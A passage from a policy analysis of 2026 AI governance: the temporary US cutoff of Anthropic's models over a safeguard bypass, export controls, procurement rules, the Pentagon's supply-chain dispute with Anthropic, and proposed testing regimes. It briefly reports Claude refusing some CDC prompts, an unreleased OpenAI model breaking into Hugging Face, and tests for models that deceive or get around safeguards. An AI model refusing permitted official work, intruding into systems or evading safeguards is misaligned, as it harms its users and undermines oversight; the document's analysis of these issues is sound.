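Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning or any contractual remedy. The nineteen-day loss probably did little practical damage. The models were three days old, Anthropic's other models still worked, and most successful break-ins exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, which organisations could fix without either model.

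The longer-term worry is that the US government could withdraw access again. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the country that produces a frontier model can cut off access within days, even for allies, and that this will matter more as defenders come to depend on AI. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, adds that the August testing framework leaves allies with the same uncertainty because its criteria are secret.

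Few allies could solve this by training frontier models of their own, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protections, including negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic machines and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. A guarantee would be most useful if it set a notice period and kept hospitals and power companies connected during a dispute.

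### Did the order help Chinese open models?

Many people predicted that the letter would help China. Four days after it, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great move for China". The US government can switch off a hosted American model, but it can't switch off model weights that a company in Jakarta has already downloaded.

Graylin and Rosenwasser offer three announcements as evidence. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted its borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence, but large models take more than a day or two to train, so the letter affected at most the timing and the slogans. The announcements show what sellers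 thought customers wanted to hear but give little evidence of what customers did.

They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the letter of 12 June, and OpenRouter's customers had already chosen a service that makes switching easy. CEPA reports that startups in America and Europe are moving to Chinese models, but also that Kimi K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Price alone could explain the move. Measuring the letter's effect would require comparing how similar foreign and American customers changed suppliers before and after it was sent.

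### Will companies still report problems?

The letter followed a report from researchers who had tested a partner's model and found a weakness, as safety researchers are supposed to do. If a narrow bypass can get a product switched off worldwide, developers have a reason to keep quiet about any they find in their own models and to report those in rivals' models directly to the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

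This chilling effect is a prediction, and Anthropic's public behaviour so far is evidence against it. Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses, opened a programme for outside researchers to submit them and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. But it had just lost its best product for nineteen days and could hardly have promised less. Its promises don't show what a smaller developer will do when it finds a flaw that nobody else knows about.

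Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first of these. If the government accepted such a scale, companies could report minor problems without fearing a shutdown. But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so someone independent should do the scoring.

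Cooperating with the government had not protected Anthropic in June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

### The government's defence

The case for the government is that it acted quickly against a serious threat with the tools it had. The President's executive order ten days earlier had set up only voluntary testing, whereas export law let the Commerce Department act the same day. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. The government could reverse a mistaken restriction, as it later did, but it could not have undone a wave of break-ins at banks.

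There is also a reason for the letter's worldwide scope. If it had named only China and Russia, their agencies could have used accounts in Singapore or Germany. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

These are good reasons for acting on the first evening, but they are less convincing for the following two weeks, when Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost daily and Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Anthropic eventually changed its safeguards for users of every nationality. The government might have achieved the same change by asking for a short voluntary pause, and the four members of Congress wanted to know whether anyone had asked for one. Fortune (2026) reported after the second letter that it was still unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials.

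Some people suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic, because the two had fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Anthropic's models. Even after the models were restored, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described relations as "a fragile truce". But OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic received an order with a threat of criminal penalties rather than a request.

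The department could prepare a more precise tool for next time. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control based on technical measures of the capability it is worried about, so that every developer knows where the limit is. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing. Since the June letter, companies have therefore been under some pressure to take part, although the testing is officially voluntary.

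### What China has done

In July, sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

By contrast, the rules China proposed on 16 October, which cover 23 AI technologies, would control the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but not their use through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Brazilian company could keep sending prompts to a restricted model in Hangzhou, but the developer might need a licence to install the same model on a server in São Paulo. BIS had made much the same distinction in its advisory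 opinions before the June letter departed from it.

China's draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases. The strictest limits would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

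Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain technology transfers, even though the ministries are still preparing final rules. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November. China has therefore begun to supervise technology exports, but the draft doesn't contain the limits on foreign users that officials reportedly discussed in July.

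The Chinese draft is better for foreign customers than the June letter because it doesn't put the services they use at risk. But it makes using a model on a Chinese server simpler than getting a restricted model installed at home, and their data is most exposed on the Chinese server. A hospital in Leeds that wants protection from both governments would do best with weights it has already downloaded, which neither government can withdraw. If those weights are Chinese, the hospital may still need Beijing's approval to get the next version.

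## Government purchasing rules based on origin and ownership

As a customer, a government can turn down software for reasons that would not justify banning it. If the Pentagon refuses to use Qwen, Airbnb can still use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ruled against the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, but accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

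Origin is easier to defend as a test in government purchasing than in a general ban, because Chinese intelligence services have an obvious reason to target the Pentagon. Wrongly excluding a harmless model also does less damage, because the government loses some money or convenience but everyone else can still use the model.

This defence gets weaker as a rule covers more of a contractor's business. A rule about what a company uses on a government contract still concerns what the government is buying, but one that covered everything else the company does would work more like the general restrictions that officials have considered for private firms.

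### The main US rules and bills

| Rule | Models covered | Exceptions | American fine-tune of Chinese weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 (Pentagon) | DeepSeek's and its parent's; other Chinese developers' only if the defence secretary decides | Research, testing, counterterrorism, critical missions | Unclear | Law |
| Section 6604 (intelligence agencies) | The DeepSeek application and its successors | National security, research | Not mentioned | Law |
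| No Adversarial AI Act (all agencies) | AI on a public list of adversaries' products | Much the same as section 1532 | Not mentioned | Bill |
| GSA clause (federal contracts) | Prefers US-run models free of adversary control | Incidental foreign components | Probably disfavoured | Draft |

The strictest of these rules applies to the Pentagon. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) bans AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts but may use it for other work.

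For other Chinese developers, the law only requires the defence secretary to consider a ban. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) treats their models as already covered, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also describes a ban on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text is narrower than either summary. Unless the secretary issues guidance, a contractor can use Kimi, Qwen or Cursor's Kimi-based coding agent on a Pentagon contract without breaking section 1532.

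The ban includes "successor" AI, but the law doesn't define the term. DeepSeek's next model clearly counts. An American company's fine-tune of DeepSeek's weights is harder to classify, because DeepSeek produced most of the model's weights but didn't develop the finished version. Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify compliance and risk liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Contractors therefore have a good reason to ask which base models their suppliers use.

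The rule for intelligence agencies in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* concerns the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service. An analyst who ran DeepSeek's weights inside the agency's own software would arguably not be using any of these.

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would extend the approach to every federal agency. A council of procurement officials would list AI that foreign adversaries produce or develop, and update the list at least every 180 days. Z.ai has recently released models so quickly that the list could fall several models behind between updates. An owner could get its product taken off the list by certifying, with evidence, that no adversary had developed it. Agencies would have to "review and consider" removing AI that a listed entity provides, which is weaker than a ban. The bill leaves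 unclear who counts as the provider when an American cloud company hosts a Chinese model.

Congress could also widen the Pentagon's rule through the next defence act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

### From "American AI" to American control

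The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, has tried two definitions of acceptable AI. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to use only systems "developed and produced in the United States" and prohibited any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. That would have ruled out a French model, and even an American model with a British open-source component.

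Contractors objected, and in June GSA proposed a looser version. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that this version would require contractors to "maximize the use of" models that meet tests of US jurisdiction and control. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) sets out the tests. A US-incorporated company should develop and run the model, no foreign government should be able to compel disclosure of government data, and no entity under an adversary's influence should develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign components are acceptable if they bring no security risk or foreign control.

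An American company's fine-tune of Qwen would probably fail these tests, because Alibaba's weights would be the core of the product and hard to call incidental. But the wording is "maximize", not "use only", so a contractor might still argue that no suitable alternative existed. The clause also does not cover models in common commercial products such as word processors, where an agency might never notice a Chinese base model.

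The clause is not yet binding. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments by 3 August before deciding whether to go further.

### Bans on government devices

Many of the earliest restrictions covered devices and networks. In January 2025 Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices, and New York followed in February. That March, bureaus of the US Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek on government equipment. These bans mainly address data exposure.

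Other governments have made similar choices. In February 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems. The Czech cyber security agency's warning of July 2025 covered DeepSeek's apps and API, but exempted its open models if their code was open to inspection and they ran locally without contacting the company's servers. The Czech approach fits the risk of data exposure better, but it would let an agency run a model with a hidden flaw.

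### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also uses origin to decide which products it will help sell. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies can apply to offer foreign customers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) says approved groups may get faster export licences and priority for federal financing. Applications were due by 30 June 2026.

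The company that owns the model must be at least 51% owned and controlled by US persons. If the package uses an open-weight model, the test applies instead to the company that deploys, integrates and fine-tunes it. But a separate rule excludes open-weight models developed by Chinese companies. The table shows how both rules apply to some possible packages, assuming a US-owned company deploys and fine-tunes the model.

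| Starting model | Passes the 51% test? | Avoids the Chinese-model exclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | Yes | Yes |
| A French company's open-weight model | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Yes | Probably not |
| DeepSeek's small R1, built on Llama | Yes | No |
| An American model trained on Qwen's answers | Yes | Probably |

The company with the Qwen fine-tune would have a weak argument that it had developed a new model. The 51% test already accounts for companies that fine-tune other people's weights, so the separate exclusion would achieve very little if any American fine-tune escaped it. Distillation, in the last row, is a more promising way around the rule.

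The ownership threshold also differs from the one in the No Adversarial AI Act. An American company that is 30% owned by Chinese investors could pass the export programme's test, since Americans would own the other 70%. Under the Act it would be a "foreign adversary entity", because the Act's limit is 20%. Neither threshold measures whether the investors can influence the model. A 10% owner with a board seat might have more influence than a passive fund that owns 30%.

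Oddly, the programme allows a package to include some Chinese hardware if the applicants describe it, but no Chinese open weights. The programme exists to promote American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries, so origin is the goal itself rather than a proxy for danger. Treating hardware more leniently than open weights would be hard to justify as a security rule.

### How a supply-chain rule reached an American company

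In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

The dispute began over a contract in which the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth then designated the company under two laws, so it had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief.

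Neither 10 U.S.C. 3252 nor 41 U.S.C. 4713 defines a supply-chain risk by the supplier's nationality. The first refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the second refers to "any person". The Pentagon has already used the power in the second law against a company in San Francisco, and the No Adversarial AI Act would direct agencies to use it against Chinese AI.

The government's case was about the influence a vendor keeps over its model. Officials first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after deployment and could presumably interfere with it during an operation. They backed away from this once it was clear that Anthropic had no such access. They also worried about undisclosed guardrails in its products, according to Lawfare. In May the government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government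 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The evidence for a vendor's continuing influence is mixed. The Pentagon uses a special version of Claude, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. The monitoring software scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't interrupt the model. Anthropic's limits on military use exist only in the contract, and it has no technical means of enforcing them. But in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The parties resolved the problem, and nothing in the court record indicates that the agency suspected malice. The refusals show that a vendor's training and filtering choices can interfere with official work even without a backdoor.

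### Two conflicting rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had not shown that the company met the law's definition of a risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that this distrust was genuine. Days before acting, Hegseth had suggested using emergency powers to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

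A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under section 4713 on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). According to Krumins (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

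Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. The judges also differed over how closely to examine the Pentagon's reasons. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true, but it applies just as well to the model of whichever company replaces Anthropic. Without some fact about Anthropic's access or conduct, the designation depends on an official's opinion of the company.

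The government has applied the exclusion erratically. In July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then within a month told them to disregard the instruction for now. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The government's lawyers also told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a tool to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By contrast, section 1532 bars contractors from using DeepSeek for such work without a waiver.

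### Would downloadable weights remove the concern?

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights no longer depends on the vendor's policies. This is true of the vendor's ability to withdraw the model or interfere with its use, but the weights don't have to be public. A department could negotiate for a private copy, which would protect it just as well without giving the model to everyone else.

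But Anthropic already had no access to Claude once it was deployed, and the government was still worried after learning this. The remaining concern was the behaviour that training puts into the weights. The Pentagon could fine-tune a copy of Claude to stop it refusing military requests, but still couldn't prove that no other unwanted behaviour was left.

Holding the weights also doesn't stop the developer from changing its terms or its training for the next version. If the Pentagon ignored limits on military use in a published model's licence, it would be breaking a contract that an American court could enforce.

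GSA's March draft contract terms said that a model must not refuse requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Law firms disagree about whether GSA kept this rule in June. Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed, while Pullin and colleagues say GSA removed it. If it stayed, a vendor like Anthropic would have to give up either its red lines or the business, which is a clearer choice than a supply-chain designation offers.

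### Vendor control compared with nationality

A buyer could sort products by who receives its data and who can change the model, instead of by the vendor's nationality.

| Product | Vendor | Who receives the agency's data? | Who can change the model in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | Chinese | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| Qwen's weights on the agency's closed network | Chinese | Nobody outside | The agency |
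| An American company's ordinary hosted model | American | The company | The company |
| Claude Gov on a partner's platform | American | The partner, not Anthropic | Not Anthropic |

Who controls the model is a better guide than nationality to the risks of data exposure and sudden changes, since even an American hosted service could leak data through a careless employee or a break-in. But under a test based on control alone, locally run Qwen would rate much like Claude Gov, even though the Chinese weights carry a greater risk of a deliberate flaw. Nationality still matters for that risk, and wherever a foreign government could give orders to a vendor that has control.

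A supplier's right to update its product creates a risk that nationality checks miss. Suppose an American supplier runs an agency's chatbot on Llama, then switches to Qwen to save money. Its headquarters, owners and contract stay the same, so a check of the company's nationality would not detect the switch. GSA's June draft would require contractors to give 30 days' notice before such a change, and to report any change that weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it. OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors* notes that GSA asked whether the clause deals with changes that affect data or outputs without changing the contracting company.

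Tests of control take a lot of work, though, because the contractor has to trace everyone involved in a model. Pullin and colleagues point out that some of the companies involved may not know they are supporting a federal contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) calls the duties unworkable for open-weight developers. A developer that posts its model online has no contract with the people who download it, so there may be nobody to make commitments to the government.

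### The case for a country list

A list of countries avoids most of this work. A procurement officer can look up a company's headquarters in minutes, and the company can hardly dispute the location. In a hypothetical department that uses 500 AI products, control reviews at $40,000 each would cost $20 million, while checking a list at $200 per product would cost $100,000. If the list wrongly excluded 20 harmless products that cost $100,000 each to replace, its total cost would be $2.1 million. The reviews would then be worth the money only if they prevented at least $17.9 million more harm than the list did. They might do so in a department that builds weapons, but probably not in one that manages parks.

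A list also leaves officials less room to punish a company they dislike. The Anthropic designation was based on trust, and it led to two lawsuits, contradictory orders to contractors and a finding of unlawful retaliation. A control test could avoid this if it ignored the vendor's attitude in the press and relied on facts that both sides can check, such as who holds the encryption keys or who can install an update.

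Better tests will also take time. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, report that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model used by a small weapons team might not be covered. Until those assessments exist, a country list is one of the few screens an agency can apply immediately.

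The main weakness of a rule based on origin and ownership is that it tests the company and not the model. Naming individual companies, as section 1532 does, is even easier to apply, but the list goes out of date quickly. The law automatically bans every DeepSeek model, including small and old ones, but leaves Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro to the secretary's discretion. Listing base models as well as companies would help with products like Cursor's, but an officer could no longer apply the list by looking up an address, because the supplier would have to disclose what its product runs on.

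## How proposals match attributes to risks

A proposal for controlling AI has to specify which models it covers and whom the government could order to act. US law applies directly to Google and Anthropic, but it affects Moonshot mostly through the American companies that might host its weights, buy its services or sell it chips. A rule can therefore cover the right models and still leave officials with nobody to enforce it against.

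The table compares the main ideas from the debate of 2026, along with a ban on business use of Chinese weights.

| Proposal | Deciding attribute | Main harm | Who would have to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | Capability | Misuse by third parties | Developers that want the US market |
| Limits on foreign-run services | Who runs the model | Data exposure | Service operators and their US customers |
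| Tiered release of weights | Capability, then openness | Misuse by third parties | Developers, before publication |
| Chip and remote computing controls | Developer's nationality | Strategic gain by a rival state | Chip sellers and data centres |
| Action against distillation | Developer's conduct | Strategic gain by a rival state | Labs that copy, and the services they copy from |
| Ban on business use of Chinese weights | Origin and openness | Dependence and hidden behaviour | American businesses |

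### Hassabis's testing body

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under government supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the new body running by the end of the year, with a majority of independent board members. The White House was reviewing a similar plan in July. According to Fortune (2026), that version would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees FINRA.

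Testers in both the voluntary and the mandatory stage would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The tests would become mandatory once they had proved "effective and robust", and a frontier model would then have to pass them to enter the US market. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough.

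The voluntary stage would let testers make mistakes before a failed test could shut a developer out of its market. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready, or on what evidence. That decision could be difficult because, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, and a certificate soon goes out of date when the system keeps changing. They would rather certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring than a single version. This advice suits closed services better than open weights, which nobody can monitor after release.

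The plan also ties the review to a model's release, so it would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a similar but more detailed scheme that would also test models developers use only internally. He would start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations and let a government supervisor later replace it with a capability test. He thinks a full scheme needs an act of Congress. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, and make federal purchases depend on compliance.

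### Amodei's two threats and three measures

Amodei also wants mandatory testing, but only for part of the problem. His statement for Anthropic separates the danger that an authoritarian state builds stronger models than the United States from the danger that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. His second category also covers models with serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

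He separates the two because different people have to be stopped. The Chinese army would not submit its models to an American tester. A criminal doesn't need to train anything, so refusing to sell him a thousand chips would achieve nothing. Amodei therefore proposes three measures:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Deter distillation on an industrial scale.
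3. Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

The chip and distillation measures mainly address the risk from the rival state, and the tests address only misuse. Chip controls could also reduce misuse. If they make it harder for labs outside the reach of US law to train strong models, those labs will have fewer dangerous models to publish.

The two threats are less separate when the model is American. Amodei says that open weights are irrelevant to the threat from a rival state, which is true of models that the rival builds itself. But if an American company published the weights of a model well ahead of anything in China, the Chinese army could download them the same day and run them on its own closed network, as it already does with Chinese models. Chip controls would limit how many copies it could run but would not take the model away. The decision to publish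 an American model's weights therefore affects both threats, and a test that measured only help with hacking and biology could miss the model's military value.

The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* says that Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, while Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. These claims can both be true if "curbs" means limits on chips and distillation. Amodei openly supports those limits, which would make future Chinese models worse without banning their use.

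### Foreign services and domestic hosting

The Little Tech Association, a new group that represents startups, wants American companies to keep their access to Chinese open-weight models. Nearly 200 startups signed its letters to the administration. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their request for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". They also asked for targeted safeguards instead of broad bans.

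One rule that would fit this request treats a service under foreign control differently from weights that an American company hosts. The government could keep DeepSeek's own chatbot away from sensitive data while letting a startup run DeepSeek's weights in Virginia. The Czech warning of July 2025 made almost the same distinction.

A careful rule would test who controls the data and the model, not just where the server is, and a government buyer could apply that test. An American reseller could pass a customer's prompts to a computer in Hangzhou, and a Chinese developer could keep remote access to a server in Ohio to maintain the model.

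Suhail Doshi, a founder and member of the association, predicted that a ban would make hundreds of companies "instantly die". This is hard to reconcile with DoorDash's statement that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. But a startup with little cash could switch quickly and still fail because the replacement cost more.

### Tiers of openness

A tiered proposal sets how widely a developer may share a model by how dangerous the model is measured to be. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues recommended basing the degree of openness on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. In a simple version, a developer could publish a weak model at once. The developer would first offer a stronger model through a service, while outsiders tested it and selected defenders used it to fix their systems, and would keep the weights of the most dangerous models closed.

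These tiers sensibly account for openness where it affects risk. A capability test treats open and closed models alike, but a capability that is acceptable in a monitored service may be unacceptable in a model with published weights, which nobody can recall. A regulator might let a developer offer a closed model that can build software exploits, if its safeguards work well, but not let it publish the weights.

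A control on open weights has to bind the developer before release, because compliance afterward makes no difference. For American developers, this again raises the free-speech problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. Applying the scheme to Chinese developers would require either their agreement or the Chinese government's.

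Beijing might agree. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, sees signals that China is moving towards tiered governance of open-weight models. DeepSeek's short-lived policy of December 2026 had tiers too. Jamestown also explains that Beijing would not want to end open releases altogether, because Chinese government, financial and military users can run open-weight models offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can cut them off.

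### Chips and rented computing power

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoint is the computing power a lab needs to train a model, long before it has weights to publish. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that China still cannot make frontier AI chips in the quantity and quality it needs, so its labs depend on foreign chips and cloud computing.

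Controls on chip sales depend on the developer's nationality, which fits the harm in this case. Their purpose is to slow a particular country's progress, and a rule based only on capability wouldn't do that. A chip seller also can't know how capable a model will be before anyone has trained it.

American policy has been less strict than Amodei would like. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review, with conditions. The government still bans sales of the most advanced chips. Its guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises, confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if they go to its office in another country.

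Under those rules, a Chinese lab could still rent chips that someone else owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that an overseas data centre will use the chips to supply a lot of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Owners of chips that are already abroad need a licence if they later start supplying such companies. BIS decides applications case by case.

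The rule requires a licence for the chips, not for a customer's remote use of them. BIS has therefore avoided most of the argument, provoked by the June letter to Anthropic, about whether remote use is itself an export. Because the wording covers exports and transfers abroad, it is less clear how the rule applies to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A bill on remote access, which the Associated Press reports has passed the House, might settle that.

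"A lot of computing power" has a precise meaning. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equal to roughly 760 of them. If each does about 10^15 operations per second and the lab achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations would take:

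10^26 ÷ (760 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or a little over ten years

The invented company's first training run, at 7.2 × 10^24 operations, would take about nine months on the same chips. The limit therefore hinders frontier training but leaves room for smaller models. A lab could also run finished models and short experiments across several data centres, because the rule adds up chips across data centres only if they are linked to work as one.

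BIS exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, because it sees no comparable threat in them. This leaves a lot of harmless business unrestricted. But some Chinese companies both run recommenders and train language models, and the same chips can do both jobs, so a data centre has to know what its customer actually runs as well as what the contract says. A Chinese hospital group that needed a large cluster to analyse scans would get no such exemption and would have to apply for a licence because it is based in China.

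The November rule also finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on closed weights. US controls now apply much more to the inputs to a model than to the finished weights.

Commentators disagree about how much chip controls can achieve. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) expects the controls to delay China but not to secure a lasting American lead, and would combine them with domestic investment. Just Security argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open weights spread innovation around the world. Open weights let companies everywhere build on good models, but the argument is weaker for training the next one, which still takes enormous amounts of computing power.

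Enforcement is a more immediate weakness. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia GB300 servers. If he is right, the controls failed to prevent the strongest Chinese open model of July. Even a six-month delay would still be valuable if defenders used the time, but nobody has measured how much delay the controls have caused.

### When distillation is theft

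Distillation weakens chip controls because it lets a lab get more capability from the chips it has. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. This is plausible for a model that only imitates a stronger one. A lab that adds good training of its own might do better, so his claim that distillation can't take labs past the frontier is less certain than his claim that it can bring them close.

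The industry letter that Microsoft published warns lawmakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Developers routinely distil models, and also use one model's outputs to test and validate another. It is not misappropriation, for example, when Google distils a large Gemini model into a small one for phones, or when a university trains on the outputs of an open model whose licence allows it. The letter accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a real problem, and asks for targeted legal and commercial measures against it.

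Amodei agrees with the letter on this point. Whether a case is acceptable depends on the developer's conduct, for example whether it opened thousands of accounts under false names and broke the terms it had agreed to. A rule against the technique itself would also restrict acceptable uses, such as the university and phone cases.

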